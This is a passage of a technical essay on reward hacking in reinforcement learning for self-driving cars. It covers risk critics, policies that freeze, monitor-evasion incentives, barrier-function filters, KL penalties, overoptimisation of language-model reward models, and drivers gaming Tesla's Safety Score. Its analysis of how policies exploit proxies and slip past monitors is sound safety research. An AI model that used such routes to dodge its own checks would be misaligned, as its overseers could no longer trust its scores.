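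In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a related method that limits the risk a learned world model predicts for a policy. This risk is 90 percent predicted cost and 10 percent uncertainty. Across four scenarios in the traffic simulator SUMO, cars trained with this method collided in 4 percent of drives on average, compared with 12 percent for the same kind of reinforcement learning without the risk constraint. They also crashed less than half as often during training. The method includes other changes, such as altering actions that the world model rates as dangerous, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the simulator counted collisions independently of the risk estimate, so the policy had not merely learned to lower the estimate.

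### A vision-language model in place of a collision penalty

DriveVLM-RL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in March 2026, takes its danger signal from networks trained on images and text. One of them, CLIP, measures how well a sentence fits an image. It compares an overhead view of the traffic with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. A detector also searches the front camera image for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and animals. When it finds one, a larger vision-language model generates a short description of the risk from the last few frames, and CLIP measures how well that description fits the image.

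The system turns these comparisons into a safety score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the score by the car's top speed to get a target speed. The policy earns the most reward by driving at that speed in the middle of its lane without weaving. The language models run only during training, so they do not slow the finished policy down. But an error in the score rewards the policy for driving at the wrong speed.

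DriveVLM-RL normally also has a large penalty for collisions. To test whether the models' output was enough without it, Huang and colleagues removed the penalty and retrained DriveVLM-RL and two baselines in CARLA, among cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The baselines were VLM-RL, an earlier system of theirs that uses only fixed sentences, and ChatScene-PPO, which mainly rewards smooth driving and has no danger signal.

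| Trained without a collision penalty | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes with a vehicle collision | 81% | 17% | 23% |
| Training episodes with a vulnerable road user hit | 33% | 34% | 27% |
| Vulnerable road users hit over all of training | 556 | 608 | 476 |
| Collisions per test drive | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Average speed at impact in tests (km/h) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
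| Test drives completed | 47% | 40% | 50% |

These are actual collisions in the simulator, and they are not part of the reward. DriveVLM-RL hit the fewest pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but late in training it still hit at least one in more than a quarter of its episodes. Its total varied widely, with a standard deviation of 176 across three training runs. Its episodes averaged 865 metres, compared with 1,390 for ChatScene-PPO, which left less time for a collision in each one.

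The vehicle collisions are weaker evidence about the language models, because a crash with a vehicle still ended the episode, which effectively penalised the policy by removing all its later reward. Hitting a vulnerable road user did not end the episode, so those figures come closer to testing the models' judgement alone.

VLM-RL had the lowest rate of vehicle collisions but hit more vulnerable road users than any other method. Its reward is based on fixed sentences that describe car accidents and do not mention pedestrians or cyclists, so it provided little signal about them. This resembles PDMS, where planners improved on what the score measured and often got worse at what it left out. However, there is no measurement of whether VLM-RL's driving around pedestrians got worse as its reward rose.

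The test drives do not show that the models' judgement can replace a collision penalty. DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 collisions per drive with or without the penalty, but ChatScene-PPO, which had no other danger signal, did no worse without the penalty either (0.53 collisions per drive, compared with 0.60 with it). With only ten test routes and three training runs, the tests may be too small to detect the penalty's effect.

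### Cars that freeze or crawl

Several other baselines in the same study avoided collisions by hardly moving. One of them, TIRL-SAC, receives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so a parked car gets the highest possible reward. It collided in 8 percent of training episodes, but it travelled 14 metres per episode and had 131 collisions per kilometre. In tests, TIRL-SAC averaged 0.45 km/h. Another baseline, VLM-RM, averaged 0.08 km/h and had no collisions. Neither completed any test routes. LORD, which penalises scenes that resemble a description of danger, failed in the same way.

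A policy can freeze even when its reward favours reaching the destination. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, explain how this happens early in training. Their agents, which learn by driving among copies of themselves, get 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Suppose an untrained agent that drives at random reaches its goal 5 percent of the time and has one accident 60 percent of the time. Its expected reward is

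0.05 × 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 = −0.40

while standing still earns 0. Most of the agent's experience tells it that accelerating is bad, so it may stop before it has learned to steer.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe two remedies for freezing. One is to keep the agent's actions varied for longer, so that it reaches the goal often enough to learn from success. The other is to drop the penalty and remove an agent from the scene when it crashes. The expected reward is then the chance of arriving without a crash, which is never below zero, so trying to drive is never worse than standing still. They kept the penalty for their own agents, which did not freeze. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.8 percent of the agents reached their goals and 0.4 percent collided.

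In other cases, timid driving is only a stage. *BXRL*, by Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, follows a policy as it learns to drive on a simulated four-lane highway. At each step the reward is

r = −1 × (collision) + 0.4 × (speed) + 0.1 × (lane)

where speed runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and lane runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Over the first million steps, the policy learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it kept right more consistently and survival had reached 0.85. After that it sped up and crashed more often, because the extra speed was worth more than the additional collisions cost. Driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 earns back the 1-point penalty in two and a half steps.

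The policy learned the trade-off between speed and crashes that its designers had written into the reward, and no estimator error was involved. A developer who stopped training at four million steps would have seen only the cautious version of the policy.

### The crash rate a reward accepts

This exchange rate can be calculated before any training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this for published driving rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They surveyed 19 papers, examined ten closely and found enough information for the calculation in nine. For each reward function, they worked out the total reward for three drives, one where the car reaches its destination, one where it crashes halfway, and one where it never leaves its parking space.

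Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. For the other two, the researchers calculated how often a trip would have to succeed for driving to be worth as much as staying parked. If p is that probability and G is the total reward, then

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Each crash then goes with p/(1 − p) successful trips and half of a failed one, so the distance driven per crash is

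km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a successful 1-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway totals −900, and staying parked earns 0. Driving breaks even when the probability of completing the trip, p, is 0.9, so the reward favours driving as long as the car covers more than 9.5 kilometres per crash. For driving to break even only at the American average of about 860,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, a crash would have to total about −86 million points.

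Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

A penalty of millions of points can make an untrained policy freeze, as Knox and colleagues accept. They argue that a designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves. Under the self-play reward, an agent that hits something once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, more than it gets for standing still. A reward lenient enough to get an untrained policy moving can therefore be too lenient once the policy is trained.

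### When avoiding the alarm pays

A monitor adds another way to lower the penalty. Suppose a risky shortcut gains the policy g points, the monitor detects it with probability q, and detection carries a penalty P. If the policy keeps its gain either way, the shortcut pays when

g > q × P

This condition does not include the true hazard. A policy can satisfy the monitor by giving up the shortcut, which lowers the hazard, but it can also do so without lowering the hazard, by finding a version of the shortcut that the monitor rarely detects.

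Suppose a close pass of a cyclist saves time worth 2 points but incurs a penalty of 10 if the monitor detects it. If the monitor detects half of these passes, the expected penalty is 5, which outweighs the time saved. If it detects only one in ten when the car approaches from a certain angle, the expected penalty is 1, and training will favour that approach even though the cyclist is in just as much danger.

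Raising the penalty to 30 would deter both versions, but the higher penalty would also apply to false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of safe overtakes, each safe overtake has an expected penalty of 3. That exceeds the 2 points an overtake earns, so the car stays behind the cyclist. A harsh penalty on an inaccurate alarm can therefore cause the same freezing as a harsh collision penalty. It also does nothing about hazards that the monitor never detects.

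A safety filter changes the sum because it blocks the actions it detects. If a blocked shortcut gains nothing, trying it pays when

(1 − q) × g > q × P

Without a penalty, the policy gains from trying the shortcut whenever the filter misses any dangerous actions. If the filter catches them all, the policy neither gains nor loses by trying it. In both cases, the policy can keep proposing dangerous actions and rely on the filter to correct them. Even a small penalty is enough to discourage the shortcut with a filter that catches every dangerous action.

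### Training with a barrier-function filter

An experiment from November 2026 comes close to this last case. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, built a filter from a control barrier function, which measures a system's safety margin and limits how fast the margin may shrink. Ten times a second, the filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The margin B is the smallest clearance in that prediction, after subtracting a required minimum. An action is acceptable if

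B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × B(now)

With λ = 0.5, a margin of 4 metres may shrink to no less than 2 metres in one step. If the policy's action breaks the rule, the filter searches for the closest action that satisfies it and checks the result exactly. If it finds none, the vehicle brakes. This fallback is always available because the filter never lets the vehicles reach a state in which braking would be too late.

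The researchers started with ten policies that averaged 0.89 collisions per kilometre and continued training each on two simulated maps, a roundabout and an intersection. Some trained without a filter, using either a reward based on time-to-collision or one based on how far each proposed action broke the filter's rule. Others trained with a filter that corrected their actions and a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. After training, all of them drove without a filter.

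| Training | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision reward, no filter | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Filter-informed reward, no filter | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| One-step filter with penalty | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Braking-based filter with penalty | 0 | 0.04 |

With the filter removed, the policies' collisions fell by 95 percent. The policies did not avoid collisions by stopping, since the rate at which vehicles reached their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second. If they had learned only to avoid triggering the filter, they should have crashed without it. In this experiment, avoiding the filter's triggers was almost the same as avoiding the hazard.

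The one-step filter comes closest to an alarm that misses some dangers. It checks only the next tenth of a second, so it can let vehicles reach a state where no action satisfies its rule. After training, policies that had used it had over four times as many collisions as those trained with the braking-based filter. This fits the incentive condition, but policies may also have learned less from the one-step filter because its corrections came too late. The experiment does not show whether any policy learned to steer toward the situations that this filter missed.

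The time-to-collision reward is not a clear case of exploitation either, since it also reduced collisions, though by less. Looking further ahead seems to matter more than the kind of formula. In an earlier stage of the study, policies trained from scratch with a time-to-collision reward had 0.86 collisions per kilometre on the map they had trained on. A barrier reward that checked only one step ahead gave 0.71, and the braking-based version gave 0.05. On the map they had not trained on, policies with the braking-based reward still had 0.59 collisions per kilometre.

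### What the filter assumes

The barrier filter calculates the result of each action from equations of motion, so a policy cannot exploit it by moving away from training data, as it can with a learned alarm. If the equations are right, the filter provably accepts no dangerous action, however much the policy is optimised.

But a filter that uses equations of motion can still fail to prevent collisions. Xu and colleagues compared the braking-based filter with five one-step filters, which also use such equations. The unsafe policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without a filter and between 0.25 and 1.22 with the one-step filters. Every collision with a one-step filter happened after the filter's rule had become impossible to satisfy.

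The braking-based filter's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The vehicles move exactly as the equations predict, and the guarantee covers only the instants at which the filter checks them.
- The vehicles start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision.
- Every vehicle cooperates and shares its position, speed and route without delay or error.

The simulator used the same equations as the filter, and every vehicle in it cooperated. The absence of collisions therefore shows only that the method works under its assumptions, which may not hold on a real road. For example, the filter assumes that cars can brake at 6 m/s², which stops a car from 50 km/h in about 16 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the same car needs about 32 metres. A policy that has learned to drive up to the filter's limit would have no room for the extra 16 metres. The tests also left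 out pedestrians and cyclists, who do not broadcast their plans.

The filter also doesn't account for right of way or comfort. In a simulation of a real German roundabout, the researchers replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles with filtered policies. There were no collisions over 115 kilometres, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The policies saved most of this time by entering the roundabout in front of traffic that had priority. Human drivers went first about half the time when the approaching vehicle was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies did so when it was only 1.4 seconds away. In one case, a vehicle already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The policies also drove far less smoothly, with about four times as much jerk. They gained time because the filter left out right of way, not because they found a flaw in its calculation. The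 same behaviour could be dangerous among human drivers who expect others to give way.

### Learning from takeovers

The correction penalty gives the policy a training signal each time the filter replaces one of its actions. Xu and colleagues added the penalty partly because a filter can hide the consequences of bad actions. If the filter replaces ten different dangerous actions with the same safe one, all ten lead to the same result, and the policy cannot learn which was closest to acceptable.

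With the penalty, the policies came to depend less on the filter. The share of actions that the filter changed fell from 13.7 to 6.1 percent, and emergency braking fell from 3.1 to 0.23 times per 1,000 vehicle steps. However, every training run with the filter also used a penalty, so the experiment does not show how dependent the policies would have become without the penalty.

These takeovers were all automatic, so the results may not apply to human supervisors. A person notices only some dangerous actions, depending on how attentive they are and how the driving looks from inside the car. Penalising a policy for each human takeover could therefore reward smooth, confident driving that hides a danger until it is too late to react. People also take over when nothing is wrong, which would push the policy towards driving too cautiously.

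Takeovers can instead serve as a test. Liu suggests comparing a simulator's safety assessments with near misses and human takeovers recorded in real fleets. If developers keep those records out of the training objective, training does not push the policy to avoid takeovers for their own sake, so the records remain more useful as evidence of how it drives.

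## Limiting how far a policy moves, and refitting the estimator

Most of the estimators described so far were least reliable on driving unlike their training data. A designer can respond by keeping the policy close to a reference policy, a starting policy whose behaviour is already familiar, or by letting the policy change and then retraining the estimator on how it now drives. Some of the clearest evidence on the first approach comes from a simulated highway merge.

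### The highway merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulates a highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, while a trained policy controls the acceleration of the automated ones. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

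Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated car on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 25 m/s. If one car stops on the ramp instead and the other 19 continue at 30 m/s, the average speed rises to 28.5 m/s, even though the stopped car never arrives.

As the networks grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, with a sudden drop at the size where cars began to stop. Pan and colleagues saw such drops in four of the five settings where policies exploited the proxy, and these would have been hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. In the traffic simulator, giving the policy finer control over its acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

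The merge tests what happens when a policy leaves the conditions under which a proxy made sense. Many risk critics fail in the same way. The merge does not test a learned risk critic, however, because the simulator calculates average speed exactly and the harm is delay, not injury.

### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Average speed was a reasonable proxy at first, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

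The reference policy for the merge imitates the standard model of human driving, and speed correlates positively with true reward on its drives. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same merge, but they measured it on drives by policies in training. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on which policy is driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

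[J(π) − J(ref)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × ( [J̃(π) − J̃(ref)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

J is a policy's average true reward and J̃ its average proxy reward, while σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The last term measures how far the policy has moved:

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

where μ(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted.

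With r = 0.8, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 1 and χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound suggests training the policy to maximise

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

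A more accurate proxy needs a smaller penalty.

Language-model developers usually penalise the KL divergence instead, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. It grows more slowly than χ² when the new policy does something the reference policy rarely did. Suppose the reference policy brakes hard 0.1 percent of the time and the new policy does so 10 percent of the time. Then χ² is 9.8 and the KL divergence is 0.37. If the new policy brakes hard 20 percent of the time, χ² rises to about 40 and the KL divergence to 0.88.

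For risk critics, the bound has two practical weaknesses. It does not apply to a policy that visits any state the reference policy never visits, so it cannot be used to justify a new manoeuvre, even a safe one. A designer also needs to know r, the correlation between predicted and true hazard, and estimating it requires data on real crashes.

### Similar actions, different states

The penalty on visited states differs from the more common penalty on action probabilities, which compares what the two policies would do in each state the new policy reaches. Small differences between their actions can add up to a large difference in where the car ends up.

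Suppose a car is on a road with two lanes in its direction, and the left lane runs next to oncoming traffic. At each decision in the right lane, the reference policy has a 0.1 percent chance of moving left, and a new policy has a 1 percent chance. Under both policies, a car that has moved left stays there. The policies' action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point in every state, but over a drive of 100 decisions, the reference policy spends on average about 5 percent of its time in the left lane and the new policy spends 37 percent. A penalty on differences in action probabilities is zero in the left lane, because both policies act the same way there.

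A heavier penalty on actions would prevent this shift, but it would also block harmless changes elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, however the action penalty is scaled, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The two penalties are the same when each episode is a single decision, as when a language model is trained on whole answers in the usual way. For the same reason, they should also be the same for a planner that trains on one trajectory per recorded scene. But they would constrain only each individual plan, and small changes can still accumulate when the planner drives in a closed loop. Qwen-Drive failed in closed-loop driving even though its reward included a term for staying near the human driver's path.

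### Results on the merge

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on average speed with each kind of penalty. The reference policy's true reward was −2.28 thousand. Training without a penalty lowered it to −57.38 thousand, about 25 times as bad, while training directly on the true reward gave −0.93 thousand. The table lists the median true reward over five runs, in thousands, at the best weight for each penalty:

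| What the penalty compares | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | −1.29 | −1.33 |
| Visited states | −2.18 | −1.34 |
| Visited states and the actions taken there | −1.15 | −1.25 |

All six penalties prevented the collapse in the median run. The best one closed about 84 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The action penalty closed 73 percent, so the merge results only weakly support penalising states. The evidence is stronger in an insulin-dosing simulation, where the action penalties left patients no better off than the reference policy did, while the state-and-action penalties helped considerably. The KL penalty on states alone was unreliable in traffic. Its five runs varied so much that at least one probably collapsed.

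Choosing the weight is harder in practice than the table suggests, because the researchers picked the best one using the true reward, which a developer would not have. With a quarter of the best weight, the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −54.35 thousand, almost the full collapse. In theory, λ can never exceed σ̃, whatever the correlation, so σ̃ is a cautious choice. That value, five times the best weight, gave −1.85 thousand, which is still better than the reference policy but recovers only about a third of the gap.

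Distance from a trusted policy is less useful for detecting harmful policies than for penalizing change, because a detector has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, while a penalty can work by discouraging all large changes. Pan and colleagues tried to identify harmful policies after training by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. They tested three detectors on 23 policies for the merge, seven of them harmful. Two of the detectors ranked a harmful policy above a harmless one 53 and 55 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The third, which used the range of the distances instead of their average, did so 71 percent of the time.

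### Where the true reward turns

A designer can also limit a policy's movement by stopping training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls during training on a proxy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face to keep improving the proxy, and doing so may lower the true reward.

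A two-dimensional example shows the turn. Let x be how often a car keeps up its speed on a clear road, and y how often it leaves extra room when passing a cyclist. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the policies fill a square. The true reward is x + y, but the proxy is x − 0.2y, because leaving room costs a little time. Training starts in the middle:

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
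|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the edge of the square | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| Finishes in the corner | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the car gains more from speed than it loses from passing closely. Once it keeps up its speed as often as it can, it can improve the proxy only by leaving less room.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The rate in driving could be quite different, because driving rewards aren't designed by random blending.

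Their stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's vector)

In the example, the angle is 56 degrees and the proxy's vector has length 1.02, so the threshold is 0.85. The proxy gains 1.02 per unit of distance on the way to the edge, but would gain only 0.20 along it. Because 0.20 is below the threshold, the rule stops the car at the edge, where the true reward is highest on this path.

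This result closely resembles the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. Both results require the proxy to increase by enough for each unit the policy moves, and a less accurate proxy must increase by more. But they measure the policy's movement differently.

If θ is at least as large as the real angle, the rule guarantees that training stops before the true reward starts to fall. In the experiments, where the researchers knew both rewards, the rule prevented every decline. But it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. On average, this reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent, depending on the type and size of the environment. If θ is too small, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. Applying the rule to a car would also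 require estimating how often the policy visits each state, which takes many drives and gives a noisy result.

### Over-optimisation curves from language models

Researchers have measured the rise and fall most carefully in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised text against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

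best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data both delayed or reduced the decline.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The merge experiments did not include a policy whose training was stopped early, so they don't show whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping would in traffic.

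A similar curve appears in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, and the formula predicted their results well.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

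√(min(log M, K))

The permitted movement should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the useful K and raises the achievable gain by about 41 percent, since the gain grows with the square root of log M. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this relationship fitted far better than growth with M or its square root, though growth with log M fitted almost as well. The theory assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that comparisons are chosen in advance, without knowledge of where the policy will move.

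### Refitting the critic

Refitting drops that last assumption by collecting data where the policy has gone. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy against the current critic.
2. Drive with the new policy and record what happens.
3. Label the recordings with their true outcomes.
4. Retrain the critic on them and return to step 1.

In the earlier example with 64 trajectories, the critic's errors were ten times as large for the eight unfamiliar ones, and one of those was usually selected. If retraining made the critic equally accurate on all 64, the lowest estimate among the eight would average about −0.5 instead of −3.5. A familiar trajectory, with an estimate near −2.4, would then nearly always be selected.

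Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of refitting. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single stage. Sixteen stages therefore add twice as much as four. Gao and colleagues did not test this result, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Ordinary noise in the scores reduces α, and by the same formula, refitting does not correct for it.

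DrivoR's scorer and the cost critics in constrained reinforcement learning are among the driving estimators that developers already retrain on the policy's behavior. But the cost critics learn partly from their own estimates, whereas step 3 requires observed outcomes.

### When repeated refitting settles down

Each new critic changes the policy, which changes the data for the next critic. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues study this kind of feedback, in which a model influences the data it will later be judged on. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Repeated refitting sets

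θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest error on D(θ(t))

A stable point is a model that refitting leaves unchanged.

Suppose a critic estimates the number of near misses per 100 passes of a cyclist. The policy leaves more room when this estimate, θ, is higher, and we assume the actual number is 6 − bθ, where b measures how strongly the policy reacts. With b = 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, successive refits give 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, converging to 4. With b = 1, they alternate between 6 and 0 indefinitely. In that case, a low estimate leads the policy to pass closely, which causes near misses and raises the estimate at the next refit. The policy then keeps its distance, near misses disappear from the data, and the estimate returns to zero.

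The general condition, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states it, is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ describes how sharply the error rises away from the best parameters, and β describes how quickly the slope of the error can change. (γ and β are not the discount factor and curve coefficient used above.) If the error is also smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, refitting converges to a unique stable point. For squared error in the cyclist example, the condition is b < 1.

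Neural networks do not generally have a bowl-shaped error, so this guarantee does not cover a typical risk critic. The policy may also react too strongly to changes in the critic. In the merge, a modest increase in network size switched the policy from merging to stopping, and a small change in a critic could plausibly cause a similar switch. Keeping the policy near a reference policy should help because its driving then responds less to each new critic, but a policy that hardly changes collects little new data.

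Keeping old data can also help repeated refitting converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds, and reports faster convergence in tests. In the cyclist example with b = 1, averaging the data from the last two rounds replaces the endless alternation with the sequence 6, 3, 1.5, 3.75, 3.4 and so on, which settles at 3.

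A stable critic can still be inaccurate, because it only has to fit the driving of the policy trained on it. If it overestimates the risk of a maneuver such as overtaking, the policy may avoid that maneuver and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

### Why rare crashes make refitting slow

The loop works best when the new policy is much worse than the critic predicts. One day of simulated driving will expose the error if the policy hits something every hundred miles, but detecting it takes far longer if the policy crashes twice as often as an average human driver.

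To measure a crash rate to within about 20 percent, a developer needs roughly 100 crashes. At the average American crash rate, that means about 53 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need two years to test one version of the policy. The next version would need its own test, and a longer one if it were safer. Finding out which manoeuvres the critic underrates would take many more crashes than measuring the overall rate.

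Developers can speed up the refitting loop by labelling near misses or letting the policy crash in a simulator, but both methods again rely on a proxy for real crashes. Accident recordings show real outcomes, but they come from other drivers, so they may not include the situations the new policy steers into.

### Keeping a separate critic for evaluation

While the policy trains, a developer can at least watch for the turning point by scoring the policy with a second critic that is not used in training. The gold model was that critic in the language-model experiments. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, so the decline would not have been visible from the proxy score alone. Similarly, the collapse of TOAD with GTRS-A's scorer was visible because the official NAVSIM score was not used in the search.

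In those cases the evaluator was the true objective by construction, or at least the official one. A held-out risk critic is another estimate, and it may share the first critic's errors, as critics in an ensemble may. Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. A held-out critic is therefore more informative if it uses different data or a different kind of measurement, such as crashes in a physics simulator.

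The held-out critic also has to stay out of the optimisation. Once a second scorer can veto plans, as in DriveTTO, it is no longer independent of the search. Using a held-out critic to pick the best of many saved policies also optimises against it, though more weakly. Even a strong evaluator can fail once it becomes the target. In their language-model experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger, more robust reward model to represent the true reward. They did not train a policy on it for comparison, because they had found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that model too.

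## Human drivers scored by a crash-frequency model

Human drivers can also adapt to a learned risk estimate when something they want depends on it. In September 2021, Tesla began giving its customers a Safety Score from 0 to 100, based on a model that predicts how often a driver will crash. The driver corresponds to the policy, and the model is a risk critic whose formula Tesla publishes.

Tesla first used the score to decide who could try a test version of "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), software that steers and brakes while a person supervises. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to admit drivers with a perfect 100 first, then those with 99, then 98, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. Tesla later opened the software to more drivers but still uses the score for insurance in some American states, although owners told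 InsideEVs for *It's Not Just You* that their premiums change little across a range of scores.

### From driving events to a score

The model predicts collisions per million miles, which Tesla calls the Predicted Collision Frequency, or PCF. It starts from a base value and multiplies it by a factor for each kind of event:

PCF = base × m₁^x₁ × m₂^x₂ × …

where x is how much of the event the car recorded and m is the multiplier for each unit of it. Tesla fitted the original formula to 6 billion miles of driving by its customers' cars, as Crider (2021), in *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving*, reported at the time. It fitted the present one, version 3.0, to more than 26.5 billion. The rounded values below come from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* and Tesla's *Safety Score*:

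| Input | 2021 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.683 | 0.328 |
| Collision warnings, per 1,000 miles | 1.014 | not used |
| Hard braking, per percentage point | 1.127 | 1.259 |
| Aggressive turning, per percentage point | 1.020 | 1.008 |
| Following too closely, per percentage point | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Software shut off because the driver was inattentive (0 or 1) | 1.318 | 1.181 |
| Late-night driving, per percentage point | not used | 1.030 |
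| Excessive speeding, per percentage point | not used | 1.040 |
| Driving without a seat belt, per percentage point | not used | 1.011 |

A second formula turns the prediction into a daily score:

2021: score = 115.38 − 22.53 × PCF

version 3.0: score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

A driver with no recorded events scores 100 under both. The app shows an average of up to 30 daily scores, weighted by miles.

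Suppose that a driver has no other events but brakes hard for 4 percent of their braking time, and then halves that share:

| Hard braking | PCF, 2021 | Score, 2021 | PCF, version 3.0 | Score, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.10 | 90.5 | 0.82 | 71.5 |
| 2% | 0.87 | 95.8 | 0.52 | 89.0 |

The driver gains about 5 points under the 2021 formula and more than 17 under the present one.

In the 2021 version, hard braking means slowing by more than 0.3 g, or 6.7 mph in one second. The model's input is the time spent braking that hard, divided by the time spent slowing by more than 0.1 g. A driver with 4 seconds of hard braking in 100 seconds of braking can halve this ratio by looking further ahead and cutting the 4 seconds to 2. The driver can also halve it by adding 100 seconds of gentle braking, which takes seven or eight slow stops from 30 mph on an empty street. Both methods lower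 the ratio from 4 to 2 percent and raise the score equally, but the second doesn't make the driver any safer in traffic.

Version 3.0 lets drivers raise their displayed score without changing how they drive by hand. Tesla assigns a score of 100 to miles driven with FSD engaged, instead of calculating one from what the car did. A driver who scores 80 by hand and uses FSD for half of their miles therefore gets a combined score of 90.

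### When hard braking prevents the crash

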